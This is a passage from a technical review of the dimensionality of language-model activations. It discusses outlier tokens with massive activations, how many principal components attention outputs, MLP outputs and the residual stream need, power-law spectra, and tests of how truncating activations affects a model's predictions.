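Delisle and Tan's dictionary for Qwen-2.5-7B explains 99.96% of the variance on held-out text, with an error of 0.00037. The first component's share of that variance, w₁, is 99.888%, which leaves 0.00112 for all the other components. Dividing 0.00037 by 0.00112 gives 0.33, so the reconstruction misses about a third of the variance outside the first component. Across nine models, this approximation came within 0.2% of the error Delisle and Tan measured directly. When w₁ is this close to 1, it needs several decimal places, because rounding it to 99.9% would change the result from 0.33 to 0.37.

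The formula is exact for truncation to principal components, because truncation leaves the first coordinate unchanged and E₁ is zero. It can therefore be used to convert published figures for total variance into the share explained outside the first component. In Llama-3.1-8B, where w₁ is 96.7%, explaining 99% of the total variance means explaining only 69% of the variance outside the first component. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the first component alone explains more than 99% of the total, and explaining 90% of the remainder would require explaining 99.989% of the total.

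### Ways to deal with the outliers

The simplest remedy is to drop the first position of every text. Delisle and Tan found that this works in Llama-3.1-8B but not in every model.

| Model | First component, all tokens | First component, without the first position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no start token added | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% |
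| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

Dropping a position works very well in GPT-2 and in Llama with its usual settings, but hardly at all in Pythia and Qwen, where other tokens also have massive activations. Even in Llama it fails if the software does not add the special token that normally marks the start of a text. In Gemma-2-2B, leaving out all special tokens reduced the top component's share of the variance from 77% to 15%. Dropping a position discards little data, but anyone who does it has to recompute the spectrum to see whether it worked.

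Excluding tokens with extremely long vectors removes the outliers wherever they occur. In an early layer of Qwen3-8B, Delisle and Tan removed every vector longer than five times the median length. This excluded 0.8% of the tokens and cut the first component's share of the variance from 99.7% to 2.9%. Cutoffs of ten and twenty times the median gave the same result. In a late layer, where the long vectors stand out less, the cutoff of twenty removed nothing and the share stayed at 75%.

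The filter discards the tokens that serve as sinks, so a reconstruction fitted without them may fail on them. Delisle and Tan trained a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 on filtered activations and then used it for all tokens. The model's loss with the reconstructed activations was 5.32, compared with 4.11 for an autoencoder trained on all tokens.

The mean also needs recomputing after filtering. In the example with 1% extreme tokens, the extreme tokens shift the overall mean away from the centre of the ordinary tokens by half the ordinary spread. If the old mean is kept, this constant offset counts as variance. This probably happened in Qwen-2.5-7B. Delisle and Tan's error figures imply that, for tokens below a length cutoff, about 95% of the squared distance from the mean still lay along the first component.

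A third option is to keep every token but subtract the first component from each centred activation, analyse the remainder, and report w₁ separately. Delisle and Tan recommend this for sparse autoencoders, and they add the component back before returning the activation to the model. The analysis of the remainder loses whatever ordinary tokens encode along that direction, but this is one dimension out of hundreds or thousands. Removing one component can be enough. In layer 6 of Pythia-160M, the second component holds 0.7% of the total variance, or about 9% of the remainder, so it does not dominate the remainder as the first dominated the whole.

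Finally, one can measure the activations after normalisation. Like scaling every activation to length 1, this keeps long vectors from dominating but discards their lengths. In Pythia-160M, the final normalisation reduced the first component's share of the variance from 64% to 6%. Normalisation also shrinks the smaller entries of a massive vector close to zero.

The third option is the safest for truncation inside a working model, since it loses no tokens and keeps the lengths. Filtering by length and recomputing the mean is a more direct way to describe how ordinary text varies. Either way, the remaining variance is spread over many components, and the first component's share of the variance belongs next to any count of components.

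### What the model loses without the component

These remedies do not imply that the first component is noise. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the two massive values in Llama-2-13B to zero at the layer where they first appear, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 4.88 to 5,729. When they set the values to their averages instead, perplexity stayed at 4.88. The model depends on these values, but they hardly vary with the text.

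Delisle and Tan made similar changes to the whole first component. In one test, they replaced each token's coordinate along it with the average over all tokens. In another, they used the average for the token's position in the text, so first tokens kept their typical large value. The figures are losses.

| Model | Unchanged | Overall average | Average for the position | Random direction removed |
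|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.93 | 4.73 | 3.93 | 3.94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.60 | 4.61 | 2.60 | 2.60 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.97 | 3.38 | 3.27 | 2.97 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.58 | 8.44 | 4.44 | 2.59 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.76 | 3.09 | 2.76 | 2.76 |

In Qwen, using the overall average raised perplexity from about 13 to about 4,600. In GPT-2 and Llama, using the average for each position did almost no harm. The component that holds 97% of the variance in these two models indicates little more than whether a token comes first. Position is not enough in Qwen and Pythia-6.9B, presumably because some of their massive activations occur at tokens whose position varies between texts.

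Delisle and Tan removed the component from the output of an early MLP in Llama-3.1-8B, and the loss rose from 2.60 to 10.91. Restoring the original coordinate at the middle layer lowered the loss only to 10.82, so most of the damage had happened in the layers between.

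## How many components are needed at each point in the network

Once outliers are set aside, the number of components needed depends heavily on the point in the network. Wang and colleagues made the most thorough comparison. They recorded ten million vectors each for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream after the layer, centred them, and excluded any whose length was more than five standard deviations from the mean length.

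### Attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream

In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the effective rank was about 60% of the model's width for attention outputs and about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. Effective rank reflects how evenly activations spread across directions more than how many directions are useful, so Wang and colleagues added two other tests.

The first measure is the number of singular values that exceed 1% of the largest. A direction at this threshold has one ten-thousandth of the variance of the strongest direction. Every direction in the MLP outputs and the residual stream was above the threshold, but about a quarter of the directions in the attention outputs were below it.

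The second test used the model's loss. Wang and colleagues set the activation at one place to zero, then put back its projection onto the first k components and measured how much of the damage this repaired:

recovered share = (loss with zeros − loss with k components) / (loss with zeros − original loss).

| Middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B | Effective rank, share of width | Singular values above 1% of the largest | Dimensions needed to recover 99% of the loss |
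|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | about 60% | 74.7% | 39.1% |
| MLP output | about 90% | 100% | 95.3% |
| Residual stream | about 90% | 100% | 96.9% |

The last column corresponds to about 1,600, 3,900 and 3,970 components out of 4,096. These counts allow different amounts of damage, because zeroing the residual stream deletes everything the model has computed about a token so far, while zeroing one attention output removes only one of dozens of contributions. One per cent of the gap is therefore a larger loss in the stream than in the attention output, yet the stream still needs nearly all its dimensions to meet this looser standard.

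The table also shows that effective rank poorly predicts how many components are needed. At this layer, attention outputs had an effective rank of 2,506 but needed at most 1,600 components, while the residual stream had an effective rank of 3,611 and needed more than that.

### How the output matrix narrows attention

Each layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 32 attention heads, and each head produces 128 numbers per token. The output matrix maps the resulting 4,096 numbers into the residual stream. Each head can write into at most 128 dimensions of the stream, so together the heads could fill all 4,096 dimensions only if no two of them wrote along the same directions.

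When heads write along overlapping directions, one component can carry most of the variance even if the heads are equally active. Suppose two heads each write along one direction, their contributions are independent with variance 1, and the cosine of the angle between the directions is 0.9. The principal components of the sum then have variances of 1 + 0.9 and 1 − 0.9, so the first carries 95% of the total.

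To find where the narrowing occurs, Wang and colleagues split the variance along each component of the attention output into the variance of the heads' results and the amplification by the output matrix, the two factors described earlier. The output's variance follows that of the heads' results among the strongest components, but among the weakest it falls mainly because the output matrix shrinks those directions. The heads' results also have a higher effective rank before the output matrix than after it.

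This decomposition shows where the variance disappears but not why training produces such a matrix. Wang and colleagues offer overlap between heads as an explanation, which they call intuitive. They rule out two design choices as the cause, since the pattern appears with and without grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values, and with both common ways of encoding a token's position.

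The MLP expands each vector into a hidden layer several times wider than the stream, applies a nonlinear function to the entries, and maps the result back. In *NerVE*, Jha and Reagen (2026) trained GPT-2 and Llama-style models and compared the spectrum of the hidden layer before and after the nonlinear function. A few directions held most of the variance before the function, which spread it more evenly and raised both the entropy and the participation ratio. This may help explain why MLP outputs occupy more dimensions of the stream than attention outputs do, although Jha and Reagen measured the hidden layer and not the output.

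### Other models and other text

The gap between attention and MLP outputs appears in every model and dataset for which Wang and colleagues give figures, but the gap between attention outputs and the residual stream does not appear in all of them. The table gives effective ranks in the middle layer, with shares of the width in brackets.

| Model and text | Width | Attention output | MLP output | Residual stream |
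|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, mixed English text | 768 | 515 (67%) | 703 (92%) | 656 (85%) |
| Pythia-160M, mixed English text | 768 | 434 (57%) | 594 (77%) | 662 (86%) |
| Pythia-2.8B, mixed English text | 2,560 | 1,670 (65%) | 2,252 (88%) | 2,327 (91%) |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed English text | 2,560 | 1,122 (44%) | 1,485 (58%) | 990 (39%) |
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese text | 4,096 | 2,356 (58%) | 3,558 (87%) | 3,140 (77%) |
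| Qwen3-8B, code | 4,096 | 2,410 (59%) | 3,495 (85%) | 2,000 (49%) |

In Qwen3-4B, and in Qwen3-8B on code, the residual stream has a lower effective rank than the attention output. Wang and colleagues mention that the stream can be low-rank on narrow datasets, but code is unlikely to be narrow enough to explain the last row. If it were, the attention and MLP outputs should also have lower effective ranks on code, but their ranks are almost the same as on Chinese. Whatever lowers the rank seems to be present only in the stream.

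Massive activations fit that description, since early layers write them and the stream then carries them through the middle of the network. The filter may have missed some of them. For example, suppose that among 1,000 token vectors, one has length 10,000, five have length 400 and the rest have length 10. The longest vector inflates the standard deviation to about 317, which puts the cutoff near 1,600, so the filter removes only that vector. The five of length 400 still have eight times the combined squared length of all the ordinary vectors. Repeating the filter until it removes nothing more would avoid this. It is a guess that this happened in Qwen3-8B, and it would not explain the low counts at all three places in Qwen3-4B.

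Attention outputs therefore need fewer components than MLP outputs in all these cases, but the residual stream is nearly full-rank only for some models and texts.

### Does the count rise or fall with depth?

Published studies disagree about how the number of components needed changes with depth. *Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) finds that later layers of Llama-3.1-8B need fewer components than early layers to explain the same share of the variance. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) finds that the number needed to explain 95% of the variance rises sharply around the middle of Llama-3.1-70B. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) reports that effective rank falls at mid-depth and rises again towards the end. The choice of measure cannot explain the disagreement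 between the first two papers, because both use variance explained.

Pooling the layers probably explains much of the first result. Fernando and Guitchounts took the last token of 1,000 short Wikipedia passages, recorded the residual stream at 64 points in the network, and fitted a single PCA to all 64,000 vectors. They did not rescale the layers, although activations grow longer with depth. Suppose an early and a late layer each vary equally along 100 directions, the two sets of directions are perpendicular, and the late activations are ten times as long. The first 100 pooled components will then be the late layer's directions. They will explain all of the late layer's variance and none of the early layer's, even though both layers have 100 dimensions.

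The number of components rises in Xu and colleagues' results because of the token they chose. Their prompts listed up to 48 descriptions with the matching words, such as "dried grape ⇒ raisin", followed by a new description and a final arrow. They recorded only the activation at that final arrow. Its starting vector is the same in every prompt, so the variance is zero before the first layer. All later variation comes from attention to the earlier tokens, so the number of components needed indicates when information about the new description reaches the arrow. In the 70B model, this happens around layers 36 to 40 of 80.

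Xu and colleagues interpret the rise similarly, as the integration of context into a higher-dimensional space, and they found it in other Llama and Qwen models and in four other tasks. But it is weak evidence about ordinary tokens, whose vectors differ from the start. The sample also limits the number of components, because the task used 1,854 concepts. After centring, the activations could span at most 1,853 of the model's 8,192 dimensions.

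The dip in the middle layers reported in *How Language Models Compress and Compare* appears in Pythia, SmolLM2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models, and hardly changes when the prompts use a different template. These controls cannot rule out massive activations as the cause, however, because those appear in the middle layers whatever the template. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues identified them as the main driver of a very similar dip. Massive activations can make a component count extremely low. By Delisle and Tan's figures for Pythia-160M, one component is enough for 90% of the variance in every layer from 3 to 7.

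Wang and colleagues avoided all three problems, at least in Llama-3.1-8B, by using tokens from broad text, analysing each layer separately and filtering out long vectors. The effective rank of the residual stream was nearly constant, at 3,664 in layer 7, 3,611 in layer 15 and 3,634 in layer 23. The effective rank of attention outputs rose by 13% over the same range, from 2,351 to 2,654.

Tokens, pooling and outliers thus account for most of the disagreement, but a smaller trend may remain. A comparison of only three layers could miss it, and so could effective rank, which gives so much weight to weak directions that it can hide a change among the strong ones. Some evidence of such a change comes from *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, in which Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026) analysed each layer of their own transformers separately and found that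 the variances fall off more steeply in deeper layers. A steeper spectrum needs fewer components for a given share of the variance, so Fernando and Guitchounts may be right about the direction of the trend even though their method exaggerates it.

### Short task prompts

Short, repetitive prompts give the lowest component counts. Using such prompts, Lee and Vijayan found that 30 components accounted for 40 to 90% of the variance, and concluded from this that language models can be mapped onto a low-dimensional subspace.

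The differences between kinds of token and between layers, mentioned earlier, can produce such a count by themselves. If we sort the vectors into 21 groups, such as question markers in layer 5 or answers in layer 20, the group means span at most 20 dimensions after centring. If differences between these means make up half of the total variance, the first 20 components must explain at least half of the total variance, whatever the questions are about. Ordinary text also has differences between groups, but it has far more variation within them than prompts about capital cities, where only the country can change and there are about 200 countries.

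A low count on such prompts is meaningful only in comparison with a baseline. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) provides one for models that choose between software tools, such as a calendar or a search engine. It averages the last-token activations of two or three requests for each tool to get one vector per tool, then counts the components needed for 90% of the variance. With 50 tools, the count could not exceed 49. Fifty random points in a space of 2,560 dimensions would need about 43, and the tool vectors need fewer. Any set of similar requests would also need fewer components than random points, so the study then uses matched prompts to measure how much of the difference has to do with tools.

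The leading components may not be the ones that matter for the task either. Lee and Vijayan tested whether a token's position along each of the 30 components with the most variance fit a simple linear rule linking question and answer. They then shifted the last token of the prompt along the three components that fit the rule best and, in separate trials, along the three that fit it worst. In three of the four models tested, shifts along the best-fitting components changed the answer in at least 96% of trials, and shifts along the worst-fitting components changed it in at most 25%. In the fourth model, Gemma 3, shifts along the best-fitting components changed about 70% of answers in two tasks but only 9% in the third.

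### Power-law spectra

Even with the same model, place and text, the count can vary from a handful to thousands, depending on the accuracy required. The reason is the shape of the spectrum. Over a wide range, the variance of the j-th component falls roughly as a power of j:

λⱼ ∝ j^(−α).

On a graph with logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line with slope −α. The larger the exponent α, the faster the variances decline. A power law has no natural cutoff between the important components and the noise.

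One likely source of this shape is word frequency, which also follows a power law, with a few very common tokens and many rare ones. If every token had its own perpendicular direction and all vectors were equally long, the average squared activation along each direction would be proportional to its token's frequency. *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings* (2026) derives a similar link for the starting vectors. In real models, the directions cannot all be perpendicular because the vocabulary is much larger than the width, and deeper activations also depend on context. The derivation therefore makes power laws in later layers plausible but does not prove them.

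Ferbach and colleagues estimated the exponent, α, because they were designing an optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights during training. In a simplified model of learning, the best value of one of the optimiser's settings is 1/α. The best values in their experiments were 0.75 to 0.85, which they report agree with measured exponents of about 1.2 to 1.3. But they also found that the exponent falls during training and is often below 1 in trained models. The range of 1.2 to 1.3 is therefore better taken as typical of steep spectra than of trained models in general.

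Take α = 1.2 and a width of 4,096. If the first component has variance 1, the variances add up to

1 + 2^(−1.2) + 3^(−1.2) + … + 4096^(−1.2) ≈ 4.644.

The first eight terms add up to 2.333, so eight components explain just over half of the variance. For larger k, an integral gives a good approximation to the variance that remains:

λₖ₊₁ + … + λ₄₀₉₆ ≈ 5 × (k^(−0.2) − 4096^(−0.2)).

The first k components explain 90% of the variance when this remainder falls to a tenth of 4.644, at k = 557. They explain 99% when it falls to a hundredth of 4.644, which takes 3,225 components, or 79% of the dimensions.

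The same calculation for other exponents shows how sensitive the counts are to the slope.

| Exponent α (width 4,096) | Components for 50% | Components for 90% | Components for 99% | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 278 | 2,654 | 3,929 | 3,548 (87%) |
| 1.0 | 48 | 1,683 | 3,748 | 3,139 (77%) |
| 1.2 | 8 | 557 | 3,225 | 2,594 (63%) |
| 1.3 | 5 | 244 | 2,701 | 2,283 (56%) |

The last column allows a rough comparison with Llama-3.1-8B. The effective rank of the model's attention outputs is 61% of the width, close to that of a power law with an exponent of 1.2. The residual stream's is 88%, which matches an exponent slightly below 0.8. If the stream's spectrum followed that power law exactly, explaining 90% of its variance would take about 2,800 components. A smoothly declining spectrum with no empty dimensions can have an effective rank of 60% of the width, so this figure does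 not mean that 40% of the dimensions are empty.

Exponents also depend on how one measures them. Liu, Paquette and Sous (2026), in *Spectral Lens*, fitted them over limited ranges of components, such as the 100th to the 200th, moving the range outwards for larger models, and got values of roughly 0.6 to 1.0. They also trained models of the same design with different batch sizes (the amount of text processed before each weight update) and found that the spectra differed systematically even when the models were compared at the same loss. Two models that predict text equally well can thus need different numbers of components, so the number depends on more than how complex the text is.

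The number of components needed also depends on the model's width. With α = 1.2, a model of width 768 needs 190 components (25% of its dimensions) to capture 90% of the variance, while a model of width 4,096 needs 557 (14%). The larger model would look more compressible as a percentage, although its spectrum has the same slope.

The measures also give widely different values for real spectra. *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling* (2026) describes a small language model that is not a transformer and keeps its memory of the text in one vector of 2,496 entries. On held-out text, it took 1,131 components to capture 90% of that vector's variance and 2,099 to capture 99%. The participation ratio was 398, and the stable rank, which is the total variance divided by that of the first component, was 40.

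Estimates of how many components are needed can differ because of the measure and the sample size. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports that the vectors a single layer adds to the residual stream cluster in about 500 to 800 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions. MLP outputs, by contrast, have an effective rank of about 90% of the width. The lower figure comes from a curve of variance explained, which reaches a high share long before the low-variance directions run out. It also comes from only 4,096 tokens, the same as the number of dimensions. With a sample that small, pure noise would appear to need only 51% of the components for 90% of the variance, when it really needs 90%.

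Whether a larger network appears to use more dimensions can depend on the measure. Jha and Reagen (2025), in *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, trained Llama-style models with 70 to 250 million parameters and varied the width of the MLP's hidden layer from one to eight times the width of the residual stream. Doubling the hidden layer's width multiplied an entropy-based count, computed from the variances, by 1.8 to 2.1. It multiplied the participation ratio by only 1.3 to 1.5, with much more scatter. The extra width mostly added low-variance directions, which raise the entropy-based count much more than the participation ratio.

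## Testing truncated activations by the model's predictions

To find out whether a model needs the discarded components, one has to put the truncated vectors back into the network and measure how well it still predicts text.

### Running the test

The test has four steps:

1. Fit the mean μ and the principal components on one set of documents, at one place in the network.
2. Run the model on other documents. At the chosen place, replace each token's activation x by its truncation x̂, and let the remaining layers work with the replacement.
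3. Record the average loss or perplexity and compare it with that of the unmodified model on the same documents.
4. Repeat for several values of k. At k = d the truncation discards nothing, so any change in the loss points to a bug.

The loss depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next. A stricter comparison uses the whole output distribution. If the unmodified model assigns probabilities p to the possible next tokens and the truncated model assigns q, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

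KL(p‖q) = Σ pₜ ln(pₜ / qₜ).

The divergence between the model's predictions with and without truncation is zero only if the two distributions are the same, whereas the loss can stay level or fall when predictions change. In Gemma-2-9B, Delisle and Tan replaced each token's coordinate along the second principal component with its average, and the loss fell from 2.76 to 2.67.

A rise in loss also needs a reference point, such as the rise from full ablation, which replaces every activation with the mean (k = 0). A rise of 0.3 is small if ablation adds 8 and large if it adds 0.4. The recovered share used earlier for attention outputs makes the same comparison, but with zeros in place of the mean.

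The other control is a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. If k random directions preserve the loss as well as the first k principal components do, the principal components have no special role. When the experiment deletes directions instead of keeping them, the control deletes the same number of random ones. In Delisle and Tan's test, deleting the second principal component of GPT-2's activations raised the loss by 0.29, while deleting a random direction raised it by 0.01.

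Their figures also show that the increase in loss from deleting a component is only loosely related to the component's variance. Deleting GPT-2's first component, which holds about 97% of the variance, raised the loss by 0.80. Deleting the second component, which holds at most the remaining 3%, raised the loss by over a third as much, which is at least ten times as much per unit of variance.

### Half the variance times the curvature

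The damage from truncation depends on more than the variance removed. A short derivation shows what else matters, and it is easiest when damage is measured by the KL divergence KL(p‖q), where p and q are the model's next-token probabilities before and after truncation. If next tokens really occur with probabilities p, the expected rise in loss is exactly KL(p‖q), so the result also applies to the loss of a well-calibrated model.

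Suppose an edit moves an activation by a small vector δ. The divergence is zero when δ is zero and can never be negative, so its expansion has no linear term. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, give the quadratic term:

KL ≈ ½ δᵀGδ, with G = JᵀFJ.

Here J is the Jacobian of the logits (the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities), and F = diag(p) − ppᵀ. For a direction v of length 1, the curvature along v is vᵀGv, which equals the variance of the logit changes Jv across the vocabulary, weighted by p. A direction that raises every logit equally therefore has no curvature, and one that only reorders very unlikely tokens has almost none. An activation can also influence predictions at later positions through attention, and adding up the matrices G for each position includes these effects.

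Deleting a principal component v moves the activation by δ = −cv, where c = vᵀ(x − μ) is the token's coordinate. The damage for that token is about ½c²vᵀGv. The average of c² over tokens is the variance λ. If the size of c has nothing to do with the curvature, the average damage is

½ × λ × h,

where h is the average curvature along v. Coordinates along different principal components are uncorrelated, so under the same kind of assumption the cross terms average out, and the damage from truncation to k components is ½(λₖ₊₁hₖ₊₁ + … + λ_dh_d). PCA minimises the sum of the discarded λs. That also minimises the damage if the curvature is the same in every direction, but otherwise it may not.

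Suppose there are two directions, A with variance 100 and curvature 0.001, and B with variance 1 and curvature 0.5. Deleting A raises the loss by ½ × 100 × 0.001 = 0.05, and deleting B raises it by ½ × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25. If only one direction can be kept, PCA keeps A. This retains 99% of the variance but raises perplexity by 28%, whereas keeping B would retain 1% of the variance and raise perplexity by 5%.

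Shafran and Geva checked the quadratic estimate in four models with seven to nine billion parameters. They pushed activations along 64 random directions, with step sizes from 0.3 to 128, and the predicted divergence closely followed the observed one. Truncation is a harder case because it removes many coordinates at once, some of them very large.

### GPT-2 with 8, 64 and 256 components

*Variance Is Not Importance* (Salfati, 2026) reports the truncation test on the residual stream of GPT-2. The last column gives the increases in loss, calculated from the perplexities.

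| Components kept, of 768 | Variance kept | Perplexity | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 | 4.29 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 | 2.41 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 | 1.13 |
| 768 | 100% | 47 | 0 |

A truncation that loses a thousandth of the variance triples the perplexity. This strongly demonstrates that variance explained is a poor guide to performance, but several features of the experiment make the exact numbers difficult to use.

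Salfati used a small sample of text from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, fitting the components on 32 passages of 256 tokens and measuring perplexity on 16 more. The 32 passages gave 8,192 vectors, or about 11 per dimension, which is too few to determine the weaker components well, so the share of variance kept on the test passages may be lower than the table suggests. Salfati did not compare the results with a random subspace or full ablation.

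Salfati also does not state whether the experiment behind the table, labeled "blocks 3–8", truncated all six blocks in one pass or one block at a time. The difference matters because each truncation feeds distorted vectors to the next block. If errors simply added up, an increase of 1.13 over six blocks would be about 0.19 per block.

Another result for GPT-2 suggests that a single truncation of this accuracy might do much less harm. Delisle and Tan's sparse autoencoder for a middle layer left 0.43% of the variance unexplained, four times as much as Salfati's 256 components, but using its reconstructions raised the model's loss by only about 0.2. The comparison is rough because the evaluation passages may differ, and because an autoencoder's errors vary from token to token, while truncation removes the same directions from every token. Truncating each block separately would show how much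 harm a single truncation does.

Truncating the activations of XLM-R, a multilingual model, to the principal subspace of the input language does only mild harm, so truncation doesn't always cause severe damage.

### Why uniform sensitivity does not explain the damage

Salfati explains the result with the formula importance = variance × sensitivity, which matches the derivation above except for the factor of one half. To measure sensitivity, Salfati added random noise along each principal component and recorded the change in the log-probability of the next token. Sensitivity was roughly the same in all 768 directions. Salfati concludes that importance must be spread broadly, so no direction is safe to discard.

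The conclusion does not follow, because multiplying a concentrated list of variances by a constant gives an equally concentrated list. If sensitivity were uniform, the eight components that account for 95% of the variance would also account for 95% of the importance, and PCA would be the best way to choose directions.

With uniform sensitivity, the increase in loss should be proportional to the discarded variance. The discarded shares are 5%, 1% and 0.1%, so the increases should be in the ratio 50 to 10 to 1, but the observed ratio is 3.8 to 2.1 to 1. Part of the gap arises because the quadratic estimate cannot hold for very large damage. Multiplying the increase of 1.13 at 0.1% by fifty would give an increase of 56, whereas guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens gives a total loss of only 10.8. The observed ratio therefore refutes the formula with uniform sensitivity at these step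 sizes, but does not show whether the assumption about sensitivity or the quadratic approximation is wrong.

Outlier tokens better explain why keeping so much of the variance can do so little to preserve the model's predictions. In Delisle and Tan's sample, about one GPT-2 token in 77 was the first of its passage, and the first component held 29 times as much variance as all the others together. That ratio shrinks in proportion to the share of first tokens, so in passages of 256 tokens it should drop to about 9, with the first component holding 90% of the variance. Salfati reports that two components held 90% after block 3, so massive activations very probably dominate these figures too.

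If so, most of the variance in the table only distinguishes first tokens from the rest. With 90% of the variance on the first component, keeping 95% of the total keeps half of the variance outside that component. Keeping 99% of the total keeps 90% of the remainder, and keeping 99.9% keeps 99% of it. A perplexity of 3,441 is much less surprising if the model has lost half of the ordinary variation in its activations.

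Normalisation adds to the mismatch because a push of a given size has less effect on a longer vector. If a vector is 50 times as long, the effect shrinks by a factor of 50 and the curvature by about 2,500. Salfati set the noise to 1% of each token's own length, which roughly cancels this reduction. The sensitivities are then relative to the vector's length, while the variances are in absolute units and the longest vectors dominate them. Multiplying the two greatly overstates the importance of the direction in which the long vectors lie.

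Averaging over tokens can also hide a direction's importance. Suppose a direction encodes something rare, so its coordinate is 10 on 1% of tokens and zero on the others. The curvature is 1 on those same tokens and zero elsewhere. The variance is about 1 and the average curvature is 0.01, so the formula predicts damage of 0.005. The actual damage is about ½ × 0.01 × 10² × 1 = 0.5, a hundred times as much. The formula fails here because it assumes that curvature is unrelated to the size of the coordinate.

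Shafran and Geva found that sensitivity depends strongly on context. They computed the participation ratio of the eigenvalues of G for individual contexts, and the median was between 23 and 47 directions in each of the four models, or 0.7 to 1.2% of the width. It was lowest in early layers, at 8 to 13, and reached 37 to 97 in later ones. For each of 50 concepts, such as expressions of trust, they also calculated the direction that would most increase the probability of related words in a given context. This direction changed with the context, and in most of the models the cosine between the same concept's directions in two contexts was below 0.2 at every depth. Sensitivity can therefore look uniform when averaged over contexts even though each prediction depends on only a few dozen directions.

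Salfati may thus be right that few directions are safe to discard, but for different reasons. Outliers inflate the variance of a few components, and many weak components probably matter a great deal for some tokens. If so, the variance kept should track the damage more closely after excluding the first tokens, and deleting a weak component should harm the model's predictions on only a minority of tokens.

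### Useful directions with little variance

Salfati also used canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the directions in two sets of vectors that correlate most strongly, to look for useful directions. Applied to blocks 15 and 31 of Mistral 7B, it gave 128 directions that overlapped by only 4% with the first 128 principal components. But the sample was small for CCA. With 4,096 entries in each vector and 8,192 tokens, unregularised CCA would find more than 128 correlations above 0.99 in pure noise. Salfati used regularisation, which reduces this problem, but the 4% overlap is close to the 3.1% expected for 128 random directions. The CCA directions were not all noise, since they predicted block 31 with 23% higher R² (the share of variance that a prediction accounts for) than principal components did.

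*Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts* (Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal, 2026) is a much larger study. It covers 27 concepts defined by word pairs, such as male and female or country and capital. The direction for each concept is the average final-layer activation of one group of words minus that of the other. The study then expresses these directions in terms of a set of principal components. Counting from the strongest, the components needed to capture half of a concept direction's squared length account for 92.6% of the total variance on average across 17 models, compared with 75.8% for a random direction. Three of the models don't show this pattern. Concept directions barely differ from random ones in Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, and they lean towards the strong components in OLMoE.

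The principal components in this study come from the model's unembedding matrix, which converts the final vector into logits, rather than from activations. Moving the final vector along a strong component of that matrix changes many logits by a large amount. The result therefore means that concept directions tend to lie away from the directions with the greatest immediate effect on the output. It does not show whether they also lie away from the directions in which activations vary most, and Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that the activation covariance may have a different structure.

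Subtracting averages could also produce the pattern artificially, because it cancels whatever the two groups of words share. To check this, Acharya and colleagues used linear classifiers, which involve no subtraction. They scored each direction at zero if it was spread across components in proportion to their variance, and below zero if it leaned towards weak components. The classifiers' directions scored −0.185 in Qwen2.5-3B. But a random direction also scores below zero, because it contains equal amounts of every component. The random baseline in this model is −0.175, so the classifiers show hardly any effect beyond it.

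*Fresh in memory* (2025) provides direct evidence from activations. It fine-tuned a model on one dataset and then on another. A linear classifier could tell from the activations which dataset a piece of information came from, but the two groups overlapped completely in a plot of the first two principal components. Massive activations did not dominate this sample, since the first component held less than 7% of the variance. The groups overlapped because the direction that separated them had little variance.

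Paris and Finn (2026), in *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, compared principal components with directions chosen to predict brain activity. They used recordings from electrodes inside the skull and from brain scanners, made while people listened to a podcast, watched a film or heard stories. For each word, a linear model predicted the brain response from a language model's activation. The language models included GPT-2, Llama 3 8B and RoBERTa.

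Paris and Finn used reduced-rank regression to find a small set of directions. They fitted a weight matrix W that predicts the brain responses Y from the activations X, took the first k right singular vectors Vₖ of the predictions XW, and used the columns of WVₖ as directions in activation space. They then projected the activations onto these directions, fitted a new prediction, and increased k until accuracy on held-out data reached 99% of its maximum at nearly every level of performance, from poorly predicted recording sites to well-predicted ones. This took 1 to 3% of the dimensions, with an average of 20 for the podcast, whereas it generally took hundreds of principal components. Directions learned from other participants also worked well for a new participant, so the small number is not just from fitting one person's noise.

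The low count reflects the brain recordings more than the language model. Predicting a single number linearly takes only one direction, however many dimensions the activations have, and noisy recordings may contain only tens of predictable patterns. The comparison with PCA is more informative because both methods started from the same activations and were tested on the same held-out data. The strongest principal components were an inefficient choice for this task.

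These studies show that low-variance directions can contain information. A classifier or a brain-prediction model can use that information even if the language model does not, so neither can replace the truncation test.

### Choosing directions by their effect on the output

The derivation above suggests how to improve on PCA. Suppose that one average matrix Ḡ describes the curvature for all tokens. The expected damage from replacing x by x̂ is then

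½ × average of ‖Ḡ^½(x − x̂)‖².

This is an ordinary squared error once the activations are multiplied by Ḡ^½, so the Eckart–Young theorem applies. The method centres the activations, multiplies them by Ḡ^½, truncates them with PCA and multiplies the result by Ḡ^(−½). Adding a small multiple of the identity matrix to Ḡ ensures that the inverse exists. In the example with two directions, the rescaled variances are 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 for A and 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 for B, so the method keeps B.

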